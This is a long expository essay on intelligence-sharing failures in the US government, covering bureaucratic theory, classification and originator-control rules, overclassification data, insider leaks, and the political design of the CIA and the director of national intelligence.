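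Agencies with strong cultures can also take on work they once rejected. The FBI, which had avoided narcotics under Hoover, received a share of federal drug enforcement in 1982, and Zegart counts drug trafficking among its traditional priorities by the 1990s. This fits Wilson's theory, because drug cases end in arrests and trials, as kidnappings do. The FBI was also good at terrorism cases when they resembled its other work, and it eventually caught the World Trade Center bombers of 1993. It was much worse at following people who had not yet committed a crime. Its agents therefore seem to have been attached to a way of working more than to any particular enemy. Such agents would probably be quicker to share a report that could help convict a spy, drug dealer or terrorist than one that only warns of what he might do.

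## How hierarchy and secrecy distort information

Information can go missing even when every officer who handles it is honest and wants to pass it on. In *Organizational Intelligence* (1967), which covers companies as well as governments, the American sociologist Harold Wilensky traced such losses largely to hierarchy, specialization and centralization, which large organizations can hardly do without.

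Hierarchy filters reports because superiors judge subordinates partly by the information they send, which gives subordinates a reason to hide bad news. Superiors also tend to undervalue what people of low rank know. *Enemies of Intelligence* (2010), a blog summary of one of the book's chapters, gives the example of Pearl Harbor, where subordinate officers understood warning signs that never reached the Army and Navy chiefs. Wilensky proposed fewer ranks, temporary teams for single problems, and channels outside the chain of command. These remedies reduce control, because organizations use rank and promotion to direct and motivate their staff.

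Specialization splits knowledge among departments, which may then withhold what they know from one another. Wilensky thought a leader could benefit from rivalry between departments by hearing the competing specialists directly, as President Franklin Roosevelt did. This takes a lot of time and skill, and it fails if the specialists have to agree on a joint position before the leader hears them.

Centralization brings pieces of information together but moves judgment away from the people who know the details. It can also make a single mistaken view look reliable, which Wilensky thought had happened at the CIA before the Bay of Pigs. He wanted people who could interpret information wherever officials made important decisions, although this spreads scarce experts thinly. He cites a study of accountants in seven companies with many factories. In the best arrangement, the accountants worked under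 the factory manager but the head office decided their promotions, so they had access to local records and still applied the head office's standards. The same arrangement can work badly between agencies, because officers on joint duty may favor the home agency that promotes them.

Wilensky therefore expected little from reorganization alone. *Wilensky on Organizational Intelligence 3* (2010) quotes him as writing that even at the limit of reorganization, "the basic sources of distortion remain in some degree."

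### Loss from one level to the next

The economist Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the State Department's Foreign Service, compared communication in a bureaucracy to the children's game of passing a whisper along a line. According to a review of his work on Econlib, he argued that error grows exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) expected distortions to accumulate under many common conditions, rather than partly cancel out as random errors might. This would leave top officials with a picture that was too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

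If each of n levels passes on a share k of the true content, the top receives kⁿ. When k is 0.9, the loss looks like this:

| Levels | Share of the true content that arrives |
|---|---|
| 3 | 73% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 9 | 39% |
| 12 | 28% |

Chains of this length exist. Light (2017) found in *People on People on People* that in 2002 nurses in veterans' hospitals reported upward through nine formal layers and air traffic controllers through twelve. He also counted 37 layers of leaders in the Defense Department in 2016, the most of any cabinet department. Those layers are job titles, such as deputy chief of staff, and an ordinary report need not pass through every one. Applying the formula to all 37, which would leave only 2 percent, would therefore misuse his figure.

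The formula also counts every omission as a loss, but a president could not read everything his agencies collect, and a good summary leaves out most of the words while keeping what matters. The value of k depends on the message. A passport number usually arrives intact or not at all, while an analyst's doubts can weaken a little each time someone shortens the text.

Downs thought that top officials needed overlapping channels and ways to bypass the middle levels, even though both look inefficient. If an item has a 90 percent chance of surviving each level, it has a 53 percent chance of reaching the top through a single six-level channel. With two separate six-level channels, the chance that it gets through at least one rises to 78 percent, but if the two share their first three levels, the chance is only 68 percent. Similarly, agencies that seem to confirm each other may be relying on the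 same spy. A president who telephones an analyst bypasses the middle levels, but he has time for few such calls and may undermine the analyst's managers.

In his later book *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), Downs added that officials can correct for biases they know about. If an agency always overstates threats by 50 percent, its reader can divide the estimate by 1.5. This stops working once the agency learns of the correction and exaggerates more. The correction also puts honest agencies at a disadvantage, because the reader will cut an accurate estimate of 100 to 67.

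Tullock favored random, unannounced reviews of subordinates' work. These would catch some distortion, but inspectors need managers too, and Downs warned that any attempt to control one complex organization tends to create another.

### What the division of labor hides

The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for concealment that results from the way an organization divides its work. Zegart explains in *Implementing Change* that this happens because specialized units become hard for one another to understand, and because their standard forms and procedures exclude information that doesn't fit.

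Vaughan's main case was the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded shortly after its launch in January 1986 because cold weather had caused rubber seals in its rocket boosters to fail. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, tried to stop it, but the procedures muted their warning. NASA had set no minimum launch temperature for the seals, and its managers expected a quantitative engineering case. The engineers' evidence rested partly on judgment, such as how the damage on earlier cold-weather flights had looked. They also had to argue by teleconference without video, so people at the other sites could not see how worried they were.

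Zegart applies the idea to the FBI, which had 56 largely independent field offices. Within seven weeks in the summer of 2001, the Phoenix office warned about flight schools, the Minneapolis office detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student, and the New York office began looking for al-Mihdhar. None of the agents working on one case knew about the other two. The separation of the field offices cannot fully explain this, because officials at FBI headquarters were also involved in all three cases. The divisions within headquarters and the low status of intelligence work there must also have contributed.

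A later example by Bendor and Hammond, which Zegart retells, shows that structure can matter even if every unit reports honestly. In it, nine analysts watch for rising terrorist activity, and a 1 means an analyst is concerned.

| | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups linked to al Qaeda | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Groups linked to Iran | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other groups | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a bureau chief alerts the director if at least two of his three analysts are concerned, and the director warns the president if at least two of the three bureaus raise alerts. The analysts report the same facts whether the bureaus are organized by region or by type of group. If they are organized by region, only the Region A bureau raises an alert, so the president hears nothing. If they are organized by type of group, the al Qaeda and Iran bureaus both raise alerts, so the president gets a warning.

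The problem would disappear if the bureaus passed on the number of concerned analysts, since the director would see five out of nine under either structure. Sharing the numbers would also solve the problem in their second example. Bureau A finds that 10 of 50 al Qaeda groups and none of 10 Iranian ones are planning attacks. Bureau B finds that 10 of 10 al Qaeda groups and 40 of 50 Iranian ones are. Both bureaus correctly report that the al Qaeda groups they watch are more likely to attack. But a director who saw the combined figures, 20 of 60 for al Qaeda and 40 of 60 for Iran, would reach the opposite conclusion. Agencies that share only their judgments can mislead a reader who would have understood the underlying numbers.

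### Secrecy as power and property

Deliberate secrecy adds to these losses. The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, argued that officials gain power from knowing things the politicians they serve do not. He accepted that governments need some secrets, especially from foreign rivals, but thought officials extended secrecy well beyond that need because it protected them from criticism. He also thought a bureaucracy naturally prefers a poorly informed parliament.

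Weber's contemporary Georg Simmel focused more on how secrets affect the people who share them. In a 1906 essay on secret societies, he observed that a secret separates its holders from everyone else and makes them depend on one another's discretion. People also tend to assume that whatever others hide is important. Weber's theory implies that an agency will withhold most from those who could overrule it. On Simmel's account, it might also exclude outsiders who pose no threat, because excluding them makes membership more valuable. Simmel was not writing about government agencies, but an intelligence officer's clearance is valuable partly because others lack it.

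Wilensky thought secrecy also harmed the quality of information. Few people can check a secret report, and people with unusual opinions may not get the clearance to do so. Yet officials often trust secret reports more than well-tested public ones. His example was Operation Mincemeat, a British deception of 1943 in which a corpse carrying false letters misled German intelligence about where the Allies would land. The Germans had good reason to examine the letters carefully, but found them more convincing because they appeared to be secret.

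Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a US senator who led a commission on government secrecy in the 1990s, combined several of these ideas in *Secrecy* (1998), where he argued that secrecy is a form of regulation that controls what citizens may know rather than what they may do. Citizens can read ordinary regulations, challenge them and complain about the cost, but they usually cannot tell what the government has withheld. Without the usual pressure against overregulation, officials create too many secrets. Moynihan added that agencies treat secrets as assets and give them up only in exchange for another agency's secrets.

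### Who knew about Venona

Moynihan's most striking evidence was Venona, a project to read Soviet intelligence cables. The Soviet Union used a cipher that nobody can break if the sender uses each page of the key only once, but Soviet manufacturers had duplicated some pages. US Army codebreakers began exploiting this mistake during the Second World War. In late 1946 they read a 1944 message naming scientists who worked on the atomic bomb, and their later work helped identify the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a Soviet spy. The government did not make the project public until 1995.

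An FBI memorandum from October 1949 records a dispute over who should know. Admiral Earl Stone, the new head of the armed forces' codebreaking agency, wanted to inform President Truman and the director of the CIA. General Carter Clarke of the Army objected and went to General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Bradley agreed with Clarke and said he would tell the president himself if the contents required it.

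Moynihan concluded that nobody ever told Truman about the codebreaking. The historians John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr, in *Venona* (1999), also thought he probably did not know about it, but noted that he received much of its substance in FBI and CIA reports. Jerrold and Leona Schecter disagreed in *Sacred Secrets* (2002), relying on a former codebreaker's recollection that Clarke had briefed Truman in 1945. That recollection was given later, and in 1945 the codebreakers could not yet have told Truman who the spies were. The 1949 memorandum is stronger evidence, but it records a decision made at one moment and does not show what Bradley said to Truman afterward.

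The missing detail mattered because Truman distrusted J. Edgar Hoover. He could dismiss a warning about Soviet spies as another of Hoover's exaggerations, but the Soviet Union's own cables would have been harder to dismiss. Truman was discounting Hoover's reports for a known bias, as Downs recommended, but without knowing their source he could not tell when he was discounting them too much.

Moscow had learned of Venona from William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked with the Army's codebreakers, years before the CIA joined the project in 1952. Clarke and Bradley apparently did not know this in 1949, so they had good reason to protect the source. They also had some reason to be wary of the CIA, because the cables revealed Soviet agents in its predecessor, the Office of Strategic Services, and many of that agency's officers had moved to the CIA. The Army did share the cables with the FBI,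 which helped to identify the people behind the code names. This looks like the exchange of assets that Moynihan described, but the Army would have needed the FBI's help even if it had no interest in bargaining. Venona is therefore better evidence that excessive caution can mislead a president than that the Army was hoarding information.

### Signals and noise

A rival explanation holds that warnings usually fail because they are hard to recognize. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter distinguished signals, the clues that point to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant or contradictory material around them. Before the attack, American officials were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, but they also had signs that Japan would strike Southeast Asia or the Soviet Union. The clues to Pearl Harbor stood out only after the attack.

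Richard Betts, an American political scientist, argued in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable. He wrote that the leaders who read intelligence usually make more serious mistakes than the people who collect it, and that most reforms exchange one kind of error for another. Officials who respond to weaker warnings will miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms, which makes people slower to respond next time. Israel, for example, prepared for a war in May 1973 that did not come, and its leaders hesitated before the attack that October.

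More sharing can make analysts more likely to have the clue they need, but also make each report they flag less likely to be a real warning. Suppose an agency has 10,000 reports, of which 10 are real warnings. Its analysts flag 90 percent of the real warnings and 1 percent of everything else, so they flag 9 real warnings and about 100 false ones. Another agency then sends 10,000 more reports, including 2 real warnings. The analysts now flag about 11 real warnings and about 200 false ones, so the share of flagged reports that are real falls from about 8 percent to 5 percent.

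This explanation fits the Phoenix memo better than the al-Mihdhar case. Many foreigners attended American flight schools, so the memo described a pattern that someone still had to investigate. Sending al-Mihdhar's details to the State Department would have added one name to a watchlist and created very little noise.

Sharing can also show that a report matters when it seems unimportant on its own. In Bendor and Hammond's first example, the report from the lone concerned analyst in Region B looks like a false alarm until someone compares it with the report on al Qaeda groups in Region A. If different agencies hold the two reports, neither agency knows that its own report is worth sending or that it should ask for the other.

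## Classification, originator control and the protection of sources

An officer who sees that another agency needs a report must still follow the government's rules on who may read it. Suppose a spy tells the CIA that smugglers plan to bring explosives into an American port next month. The CIA sends its report to the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), where an analyst thinks the Coast Guard should have it too.

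The basic rules come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, supervises classification across the government. Its *ISOO Notice 2026-05* (2026) still treated the order as binding in August 2026, and none of the office's later notices, up to November 4, announced a replacement. The National Security Council staff began overhauling the rules in 2022, but the discussions produced no new policies, according to the office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

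### How a report gets its level

Only an official with "original classification authority" can classify new information. The official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security, and the information must concern a listed subject, such as military plans or intelligence sources. Information is Confidential if disclosure would cause "damage," Secret if it would cause "serious damage" and Top Secret if it would cause "exceptionally grave damage." An official with significant doubts should choose the lower level, or not classify the information at all.

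In fiscal 2024, 1,661 officials held this authority. The CIA officer who writes the report about the smugglers is probably not one of them, so he looks up that type of information in a classification guide and applies the level listed there. When the DIA analyst quotes the report, he copies its marking. The government calls both steps derivative classification, and neither requires original classification authority.

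A new document takes the highest classification level of anything in it and stays classified for as long as any of its sources does. One wrong marking can therefore raise the level of later documents. Suppose 5 percent of paragraphs that should be Secret are wrongly marked Top Secret. An assessment that draws on ten paragraphs that should be Secret then has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one of the errors (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40), which would make the whole document Top Secret. Writers limit the problem by marking each paragraph separately, so that a reader can extract those with a lower level.

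### Who may read it

A security clearance means the government has judged that it can trust a person with secrets up to a certain level, but it does not entitle that person to read any particular secret. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, and whoever holds the information decides whether that need exists. A Coast Guard officer with a Top Secret clearance who wants a DIA report therefore depends on a DIA analyst's opinion of whether the Coast Guard needs it.

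A compartment narrows access further. Even a cleared officer with an obvious need must wait until the officials who control its list of readers add him, and he cannot ask to be added if he does not know the compartment exists.

The CIA may also have marked the report ORCON, short for "originator controlled," which forbids recipients to pass it on without the consent of the agency that produced it. ODNI's 2012 guidance, *Application of Dissemination Controls*, lets the DIA analyst show the report to colleagues throughout his agency and to officials who directly support the secretary of defense. The Coast Guard belongs to another department, so unless the CIA approved it as a reader in advance, the analyst must send the CIA a request explaining who would read the report, how they would use it and why they need it.

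The CIA then has three days to review the request and should generally decide within seven days. It must answer an urgent request within 24 hours. If the analyst needs an answer in less than eight hours because of an imminent threat to life or the country, he can use the executive order's emergency procedure instead. The CIA must give written reasons for a refusal, and the DIA can appeal to the director of national intelligence.

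The Coast Guard could not use the report to search the smugglers' ship until the CIA agreed. The ORCON (originator controlled) marking requires advance permission for any investigative, operational or legal action based on the report, because the smugglers might infer from a search of exactly the right ship that someone had talked. The analyst also cannot avoid this restriction by paraphrasing the report, since an assessment that uses it may go only to the report's authorized readers.

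Originators once had even more control. The CIA's *Security Controls on the Dissemination of Intelligence Information* contains the old "third-agency rule," under which a recipient needed permission to give another agency a classified document in its original form, even if the document had no special marking. The 2009 order reversed this default, so a recipient may now pass a document to any agency that meets the conditions for access, unless the originator has marked it otherwise.

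### What the rules require and what they permit

By law, the director of national intelligence must protect intelligence sources and methods from unauthorized disclosure. Congress gave this duty to the head of the CIA in 1947 and transferred it to the new director in 2004. In a 1985 case that Sales quotes, the Supreme Court called sources and methods "the heart of all intelligence operations." But giving a report to a cleared officer who needs it is an authorized disclosure, so the duty does not by itself require the CIA to withhold anything from the Coast Guard. The same law makes the director responsible for giving the agencies as much access to intelligence as security allows.

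The rules are stricter if the report came from an allied government. The executive order presumes that any unauthorized disclosure of such information causes damage, and it requires at least as much protection as the ally asked for. An ally can also refuse to provide a report unless it keeps control over further sharing, and the American agency must then apply the ORCON marking. The CIA could ask the ally to let the Coast Guard see the report but could not give permission itself. An ally that found its report at an agency it had never approved might send less next time. ODNI tells negotiators to agree to as few of these conditions as they can.

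| Situation | Rule | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed reader has no clearance | The holder must withhold | The head of an agency, in an emergency |
| The proposed reader has no need to know | The holder must withhold | The holder, who judges the need |
| An ally controls onward sharing | The American agency must withhold until the ally agrees | The ally |
| A recipient holds an ORCON report | The recipient must withhold until the originator agrees | The originator |
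| The originator receives an ORCON request | It may agree or refuse | The originator, then the director of national intelligence on appeal |
| The report has no ORCON marking and the reader qualifies | The holder may share | The holder |

A DIA analyst who waits for the CIA's permission before sharing its ORCON (originator-controlled) report with the Coast Guard is obeying the rules. The CIA is hoarding if it refuses permission when sharing would put no source or operation at risk. Withholding under the need-to-know rule is harder to categorize, because the rule requires officers to withhold a report from people who don't need it but lets them decide who needs it.

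### The incentives in the rules

The order provides for sanctions against officials who classify information improperly or fail to protect it. But unauthorized disclosure can also bring a long prison sentence, while needless secrecy is seldom noticed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* proposes financial penalties for the leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and cash awards for employees who successfully challenge a marking.

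It is much easier to copy a marking than to challenge it. The order says that employees should challenge markings they think are wrong, forbids retaliation and allows appeals to an interagency panel. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that employees had brought hundreds of challenges in the previous year, most of them in a few agencies, and had won 8 percent. Agencies made about 49 million derivative classification decisions in fiscal 2017, so even a thousand challenges would have been one for every 49,000. The low success rate could mean that most disputed markings were right, or that agencies seldom admit mistakes.

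Missing paperwork also discourages challenges to classification. When the Information Security Oversight Office inspected 161 classified documents at five agencies in fiscal 2024, it found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of them. The most common error was a missing list of sources, without which a reader can't easily tell where a marking came from. Because many of the errors were of this kind, the 34 percent figure doesn't measure how many documents were overclassified.

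ORCON leaves the decision to the agency that knows most about the risk of sharing and least about the benefit. The CIA knows how few people could have told its spy about the explosives, while the Coast Guard knows which ships it could search. If the CIA refuses to share, it protects its spy but leaves people at the port in danger. ODNI tries to correct this by making the requester explain why it needs the information. In its guidance, it also tells originators to weigh the benefits of sharing against "the risks associated with denying the request," but both are reasons to share. This comparison omits the danger to the source, presumably through careless drafting, though originators are unlikely to overlook that danger.

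Offices also interpret the rules differently. ODNI's technical standard *ORCON Need-To-Know Access* acknowledges that access decisions have historically depended on local interpretations and so have not been uniform.

### How much is overclassified

Officials' estimates of overclassification are high but rough. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that as much as half of classified information might be overclassified. Thomas Kean, who chaired the 9/11 Commission, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been secret. Rodney McDaniel, who had worked on the National Security Council staff under President Ronald Reagan, thought only about a tenth of classification protected genuine secrets. These estimates were personal impressions of different sets of documents, and none came from a random sample.

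The figures below come from the Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President 2004* and its report for 2024, Aftergood (2006), INFOdocket's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012) and the Knight First Amendment Institute.

| Fiscal year | Officials with original authority | Original decisions | Larger totals |
|---|---|---|---|
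| 2004 | 4,007 | 351,150 | 15.6 million original and derivative |
| 2005 | – | – | 14.2 million original and derivative |
| 2011 | 2,362 | – | – |
| 2017 | – | 58,501 | 49 million derivative |
| 2024 | 1,661 | No government-wide count | No government-wide count |

The number of officials who can make original classification decisions fell by more than half between 2004 and 2024. This may have done little to reduce secrecy, because derivative decisions outnumbered original ones by more than 800 to one in 2017. Derivative decisions appear to have increased, but this is uncertain because agencies were writing far more email by then and had changed what they counted.

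The Information Security Oversight Office stopped publishing government-wide classification totals after 2017 because the agencies' data were too poor and inconsistent. In its report for 2018, it said that rebuilding its data collection would take several years. The problem remained in 2024, when one agency reported creating hundreds of classified documents and inspectors found that most were email replies or forwards. Even with better counts, finding out how many markings were wrong would require independent reviewers to examine a random sample.

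Data on costs are also unreliable. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and just over $983 million in 2024. The oversight office could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed how they accounted for it.

Overclassification also contributes less to hoarding between agencies than readers might infer from these figures. An FBI agent with a Top Secret clearance can read a report that was marked Top Secret but should have been Secret. Overclassifying a report mainly keeps it from people with lower clearances or none, such as local police, and from people who work on less secure networks. Within the intelligence agencies, a compartment or an ORCON marking is usually the greater obstacle.

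### What one insider can take

Secrecy rules protect people who have no say in how widely agencies share information. In July 2026 President Trump said Bill Pulte, one of his officials, could declassify "whatever" he wanted. A former official said careless declassification could ruin tools for breaking into foreign computers, damage relations with allies and get people killed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump says Pulte can declassify 'whatever' he wants*). Spies inside the agencies, such as Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI, have shown that a secret may not be safe even among cleared colleagues.

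Suppose that N people can read a report and that each has an independent chance q of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

If each reader independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 percent with 1,000 readers and 63 percent with 100,000. Sharing can also increase how much each leaker can take. If agencies double both the number of readers and the number of documents each can open, they quadruple the number of documents they can expect to lose.

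Combining documents can also create new secrets. The executive order lets officials classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts together reveal something damaging that none reveals alone. A shared database that helps an analyst find a connection would also help a foreign spy who gained access to it.

Three leaks have shaped the debate over access. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave files to the website WikiLeaks, which published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*. Manning had also copied about 250,000 State Department cables, which the department had made available on a military network so that other agencies could use them. This is the clearest case of sharing increasing the damage one person could do. Afterward,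 the State Department disconnected its cable database from that network, and the military restricted the copying of files from classified computers onto discs and portable drives. A presidential order then required agencies to look for insider threats and, as Defense Daily reported, to appoint a senior official to oversee the sharing and protection of classified information.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had managed NSA computer systems, gave journalists many of the agency's documents. The NSA announced it would cut about 90 percent of its system administrators and require two people for some sensitive tasks. The number of people eligible for a clearance fell from about 5.1 million in October 2013 to about 4.5 million a year later, though the leak was probably not the only reason.

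Jack Teixeira, a young member of the Air National Guard who maintained computer networks, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine and other subjects in an online chat group. The documents came to public attention in 2023. His supervisors had warned him about looking at intelligence he did not need, but he kept his access. The Pentagon then shortened the distribution lists for some of its intelligence briefings, and the Air Force temporarily took away his unit's intelligence mission. A court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

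The leaks are strong evidence for limiting how much one person can open and copy, but weaker evidence for letting an originator block a request for a particular report. Snowden and Teixeira had access because they maintained computers, not because an agency had approved them as readers. ORCON might have kept some reports off the networks that Manning and Teixeira used, but so might better enforcement of the need-to-know rule. Restricting copying and requiring two people for a task can reduce the damage without excluding any legitimate readers, whereas the shorter lists and the disconnected database also cut off people who had done nothing wrong.

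### Attempts to loosen control

Some rules encourage originators to edit reports for wider sharing, as the CIA's reports officers do. An older directive from the Director of Central Intelligence, who led the intelligence agencies until 2005, told officers to "write for the consumer" but let the originator decide how much protection a report needed. The 2012 guidance goes further and requires originators of ORCON reports to separate details about sources from the rest. One common method is a tearline, a line below which the originator writes a less sensitive version that recipients can share more widely.

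In the smuggling case, the part below the line might warn only that someone may try to bring explosives through a certain port next month. The Coast Guard could then search more ships there without learning who the source was. But the CIA still decides what to put below the line, and the more detail it removes, the more ships the Coast Guard has to search.

Other measures help people find reports and ask for them. ODNI's *ICD 710*, a directive on markings, requires originators to put contact details at the end of each intelligence product so that readers know whom to ask. A 2009 directive requires agencies to make most of their reports discoverable, so a cleared analyst at another agency can learn that a report exists and request it even if he can't open it. This helps because the deadlines in the ORCON rules start only when someone makes a request. The agencies also have shared online workspaces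 where members can post approved ORCON reports but can't send them to outsiders without permission.

To judge these measures, outsiders would need to know how often originators refuse requests and how often the director of national intelligence overrules them. The 2012 guidance tells agencies to keep figures on approvals and denials, but the figures do not appear to be public.

Congress tried to change the incentives through the Reducing Over-Classification Act of October 2010. The act required more training and reviews by inspectors general, and it allowed but did not require agencies to consider accurate classification when giving cash awards. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) records its members' view that overclassification was still slowing the sharing of intelligence fifteen years later. This does not show that the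 act failed, because the problem might have become worse without it.

The Pentagon is now trying to automate part of its classification work. Its deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, complained in an October 2026 memorandum that outdated procedures were "trapping vital data in stovepipes," according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. He ordered a limited trial of AI tools within 180 days. The tools might apply classification guides more consistently than people do, but they would also repeat any mistakes in the guides. The oversight office examined nine guides in fiscal 2024 and found deficiencies in eight.

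Sales considers a more radical change, borrowed from the compulsory licenses in copyright law. An agency could use another's report without permission, and the originator would receive compensation. Compensation could make up for lost credit or influence but not for the death of a source, so originators would still need a way to object when using the report would put a source in real danger.

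## Political design and resistance to reform

A rule that let one agency use another's reports without permission would need someone to enforce it. In 1947 and again in 2004, Congress created an official to make the intelligence agencies work together. Each time, it gave the official little power over the departments he had to coordinate, possibly because those departments helped design the job.

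### Why opponents get a say in the design

Terry Moe wrote in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." Creating an agency usually requires a law, which has to get through committees, both chambers of Congress and the White House. Opponents who can't defeat the bill can often delay it, so its supporters offer them concessions. The opponents ask for features that will make the agency slow or easy to influence, such as divided authority and extra appeals. The supporters may lose the next election, so they also write detailed rules to stop a hostile successor from misusing the agency, and those rules still restrict it when its supporters are in power.

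One of Moe's examples is the workplace safety law of 1970. Labor unions wanted the Labor Department to run the whole program, while business groups preferred separate bodies. The final law gave inspections and safety standards to the Labor Department, research to an institute in the health department, and appeals to an independent commission.

This theory assumes that organized groups closely watch the agency. In *Flawed by Design* (1999), Zegart argued that few such groups watch national security agencies. Factory owners know what safety inspections cost them, but whether the Navy shares its intercepts with the CIA is something hardly any voters know. Members of Congress gain few votes by studying the question, and secrecy makes that work harder.

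Other departments pay close attention to how an intelligence agency is designed. A safety regulator can inspect a factory without help from the Agriculture Department, but an agency that combines intelligence needs reports from the military, the State Department and the FBI. They lose any authority it gains over those reports, so in Zegart's account it is these departments that demand concessions. The president has the strongest interest in an agency that works, but he needs the departments' support on other matters and can't use all his influence on the agency's design. Zegart also expected a weak design to last, because the departments that had wanted it would resist later changes.

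### The founding of the CIA

In November 1944 William Donovan, the head of the Office of Strategic Services, proposed a permanent intelligence service that would report directly to the president. The armed services, the State Department and the FBI all had their own intelligence work to protect. In February 1945 someone leaked the plan to newspapers hostile to President Roosevelt, and they compared the proposed service to the Gestapo. Donovan suspected J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, but nobody has proved who leaked the plan.

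President Truman closed Donovan's office that autumn. In January 1946 he created the Central Intelligence Group, which had no budget or permanent staff of its own. The State, War and Navy departments provided its funds and lent it staff, and their secretaries supervised it.

The group's leaders soon wanted a law of their own, but Truman cared more about merging the armed services, which the Army and Navy had been fighting over since the war. His aides added intelligence to the merger bill but kept only a few general provisions on it, because a dispute over the details might have endangered the merger. The departments could accept a CIA that had no power to command them, so they did not need to defeat it.

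The National Security Act of 1947 directed the CIA to "correlate and evaluate" intelligence, but provided that the departments "shall continue to collect, evaluate, correlate, and disseminate departmental intelligence." The CIA's director could inspect the departments' intelligence only as far as the National Security Council recommended and the president approved, and the heads of the main departments sat on that council. The FBI got even better terms, because it had to hand over information essential to national security only when the CIA's director asked for it in writing, which was difficult if he did not know the FBI had it.

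The act also let the CIA perform "such other functions and duties" as the council might direct. Within a year, the council had used this clause to assign the agency covert operations, which grew much faster than its power to coordinate. Congress had created the CIA to bring information together, but the agency thus acquired more spies, operations and secrets of its own.

Warner (2001), in *Flawed by Design*, a review for the CIA's journal, considers Zegart's book alongside David Rudgers's history of the agency's origins, *Creating the Secret State*. A rival to Zegart's explanation of the 1947 act is that its drafters divided intelligence work to protect Americans' liberty. In May 1945 Truman wrote, "We want no Gestapo or Secret Police," and members of Congress raised the same fear during hearings on the bill. The act denied the CIA any police, subpoena or law enforcement powers and any internal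 security functions.

That fear accounts well for the separation between the CIA and the FBI, but less well for the clause that preserved the departments' own intelligence work, since a CIA with authority over the Navy's reports on Soviet submarines would have posed little danger to civil liberties. The ban on police powers fits both explanations, because it protected citizens from the CIA and also protected Hoover from a competitor. To the extent that liberty was the motive, Congress chose to accept some loss of information between the two agencies. A reformer who wants to remove the barrier has to say what will protect citizens instead.

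### What the departments kept in 2004

Reformers had unusual advantages after September 11. Victims' families lobbied effectively, the 9/11 Commission's report became a bestseller, and 2004 was an election year. The commission wanted a national intelligence director with real control over the agencies' budgets and a say in who led them.

The Pentagon's allies in Congress objected. Duncan Hunter, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, argued that a new director could come between troops in battle and the satellites they relied on. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also wrote in support of keeping the secretary of defense as the channel for the Pentagon's intelligence agencies' money. The bill stalled in November. Congress passed it in December, after negotiators agreed on section 1018, which requires the president to issue guidelines for using the director's powers in a way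 that "respects and does not abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads.

Hunter's concern was reasonable, because a commander under fire can't wait while officials in Washington decide who gets to use a satellite first. But section 1018 applies to every department, in peacetime as well as war. A 2008 presidential order told any department head who thinks the director has violated that section to raise the matter with the director, the National Security Council or the president. A determined department can therefore negotiate over an instruction instead of following it.

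The law also limits how much money the director can move. Unless the department head concerned consents, transfers out of an agency in a year must total less than $150 million and less than 5 percent of the agency's money from the national program. For an agency that receives $2 billion, the 5 percent rule limits transfers to $100 million. For one that receives $10 billion, the limit is $150 million, or 1.5 percent, so the director has proportionally less power over the largest agencies.

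The CIA also resisted the new office. In 2009 Dennis Blair, then the director of national intelligence, tried to choose his own representatives in some foreign capitals, a role that had belonged to the CIA's station chiefs. Leon Panetta, the CIA director, told his officers to ignore the order, and the White House sided with him. Blair left the following year. Lillis, Cohen and Holmes (2026), in *Trump’s acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*, write that ODNI's authority relative to the CIA has risen and fallen with each administration. This is what one would expect if the law leaves so many disputes to presidents.

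The 2004 law supports the part of Zegart's theory about rival departments and weakens the part about the absence of interest groups. The families had enough influence to get a law passed, but the departments had more influence over its details, which few members of the public followed.

### Why most recommendations went nowhere

For *Spying Blind*, Zegart also studied attempts to reform the agencies between the end of the Cold War and September 11. A dozen major unclassified studies made more than 500 recommendations, 340 of them about the intelligence agencies.

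| Outcome by September 11, 2001 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Some action, but not full implementation | 37 | 11% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |
| Total | 340 | 100% |

Zegart blames the same three causes as in her 2005 article: the nature of bureaucratic organizations, self-interest and the fragmented federal government. Agency staff come to see their routines as the right way to work. Presidents have little time for intelligence reform, and legislators have even less reason to pursue it. Fragmentation gives opponents many chances to block a reform.

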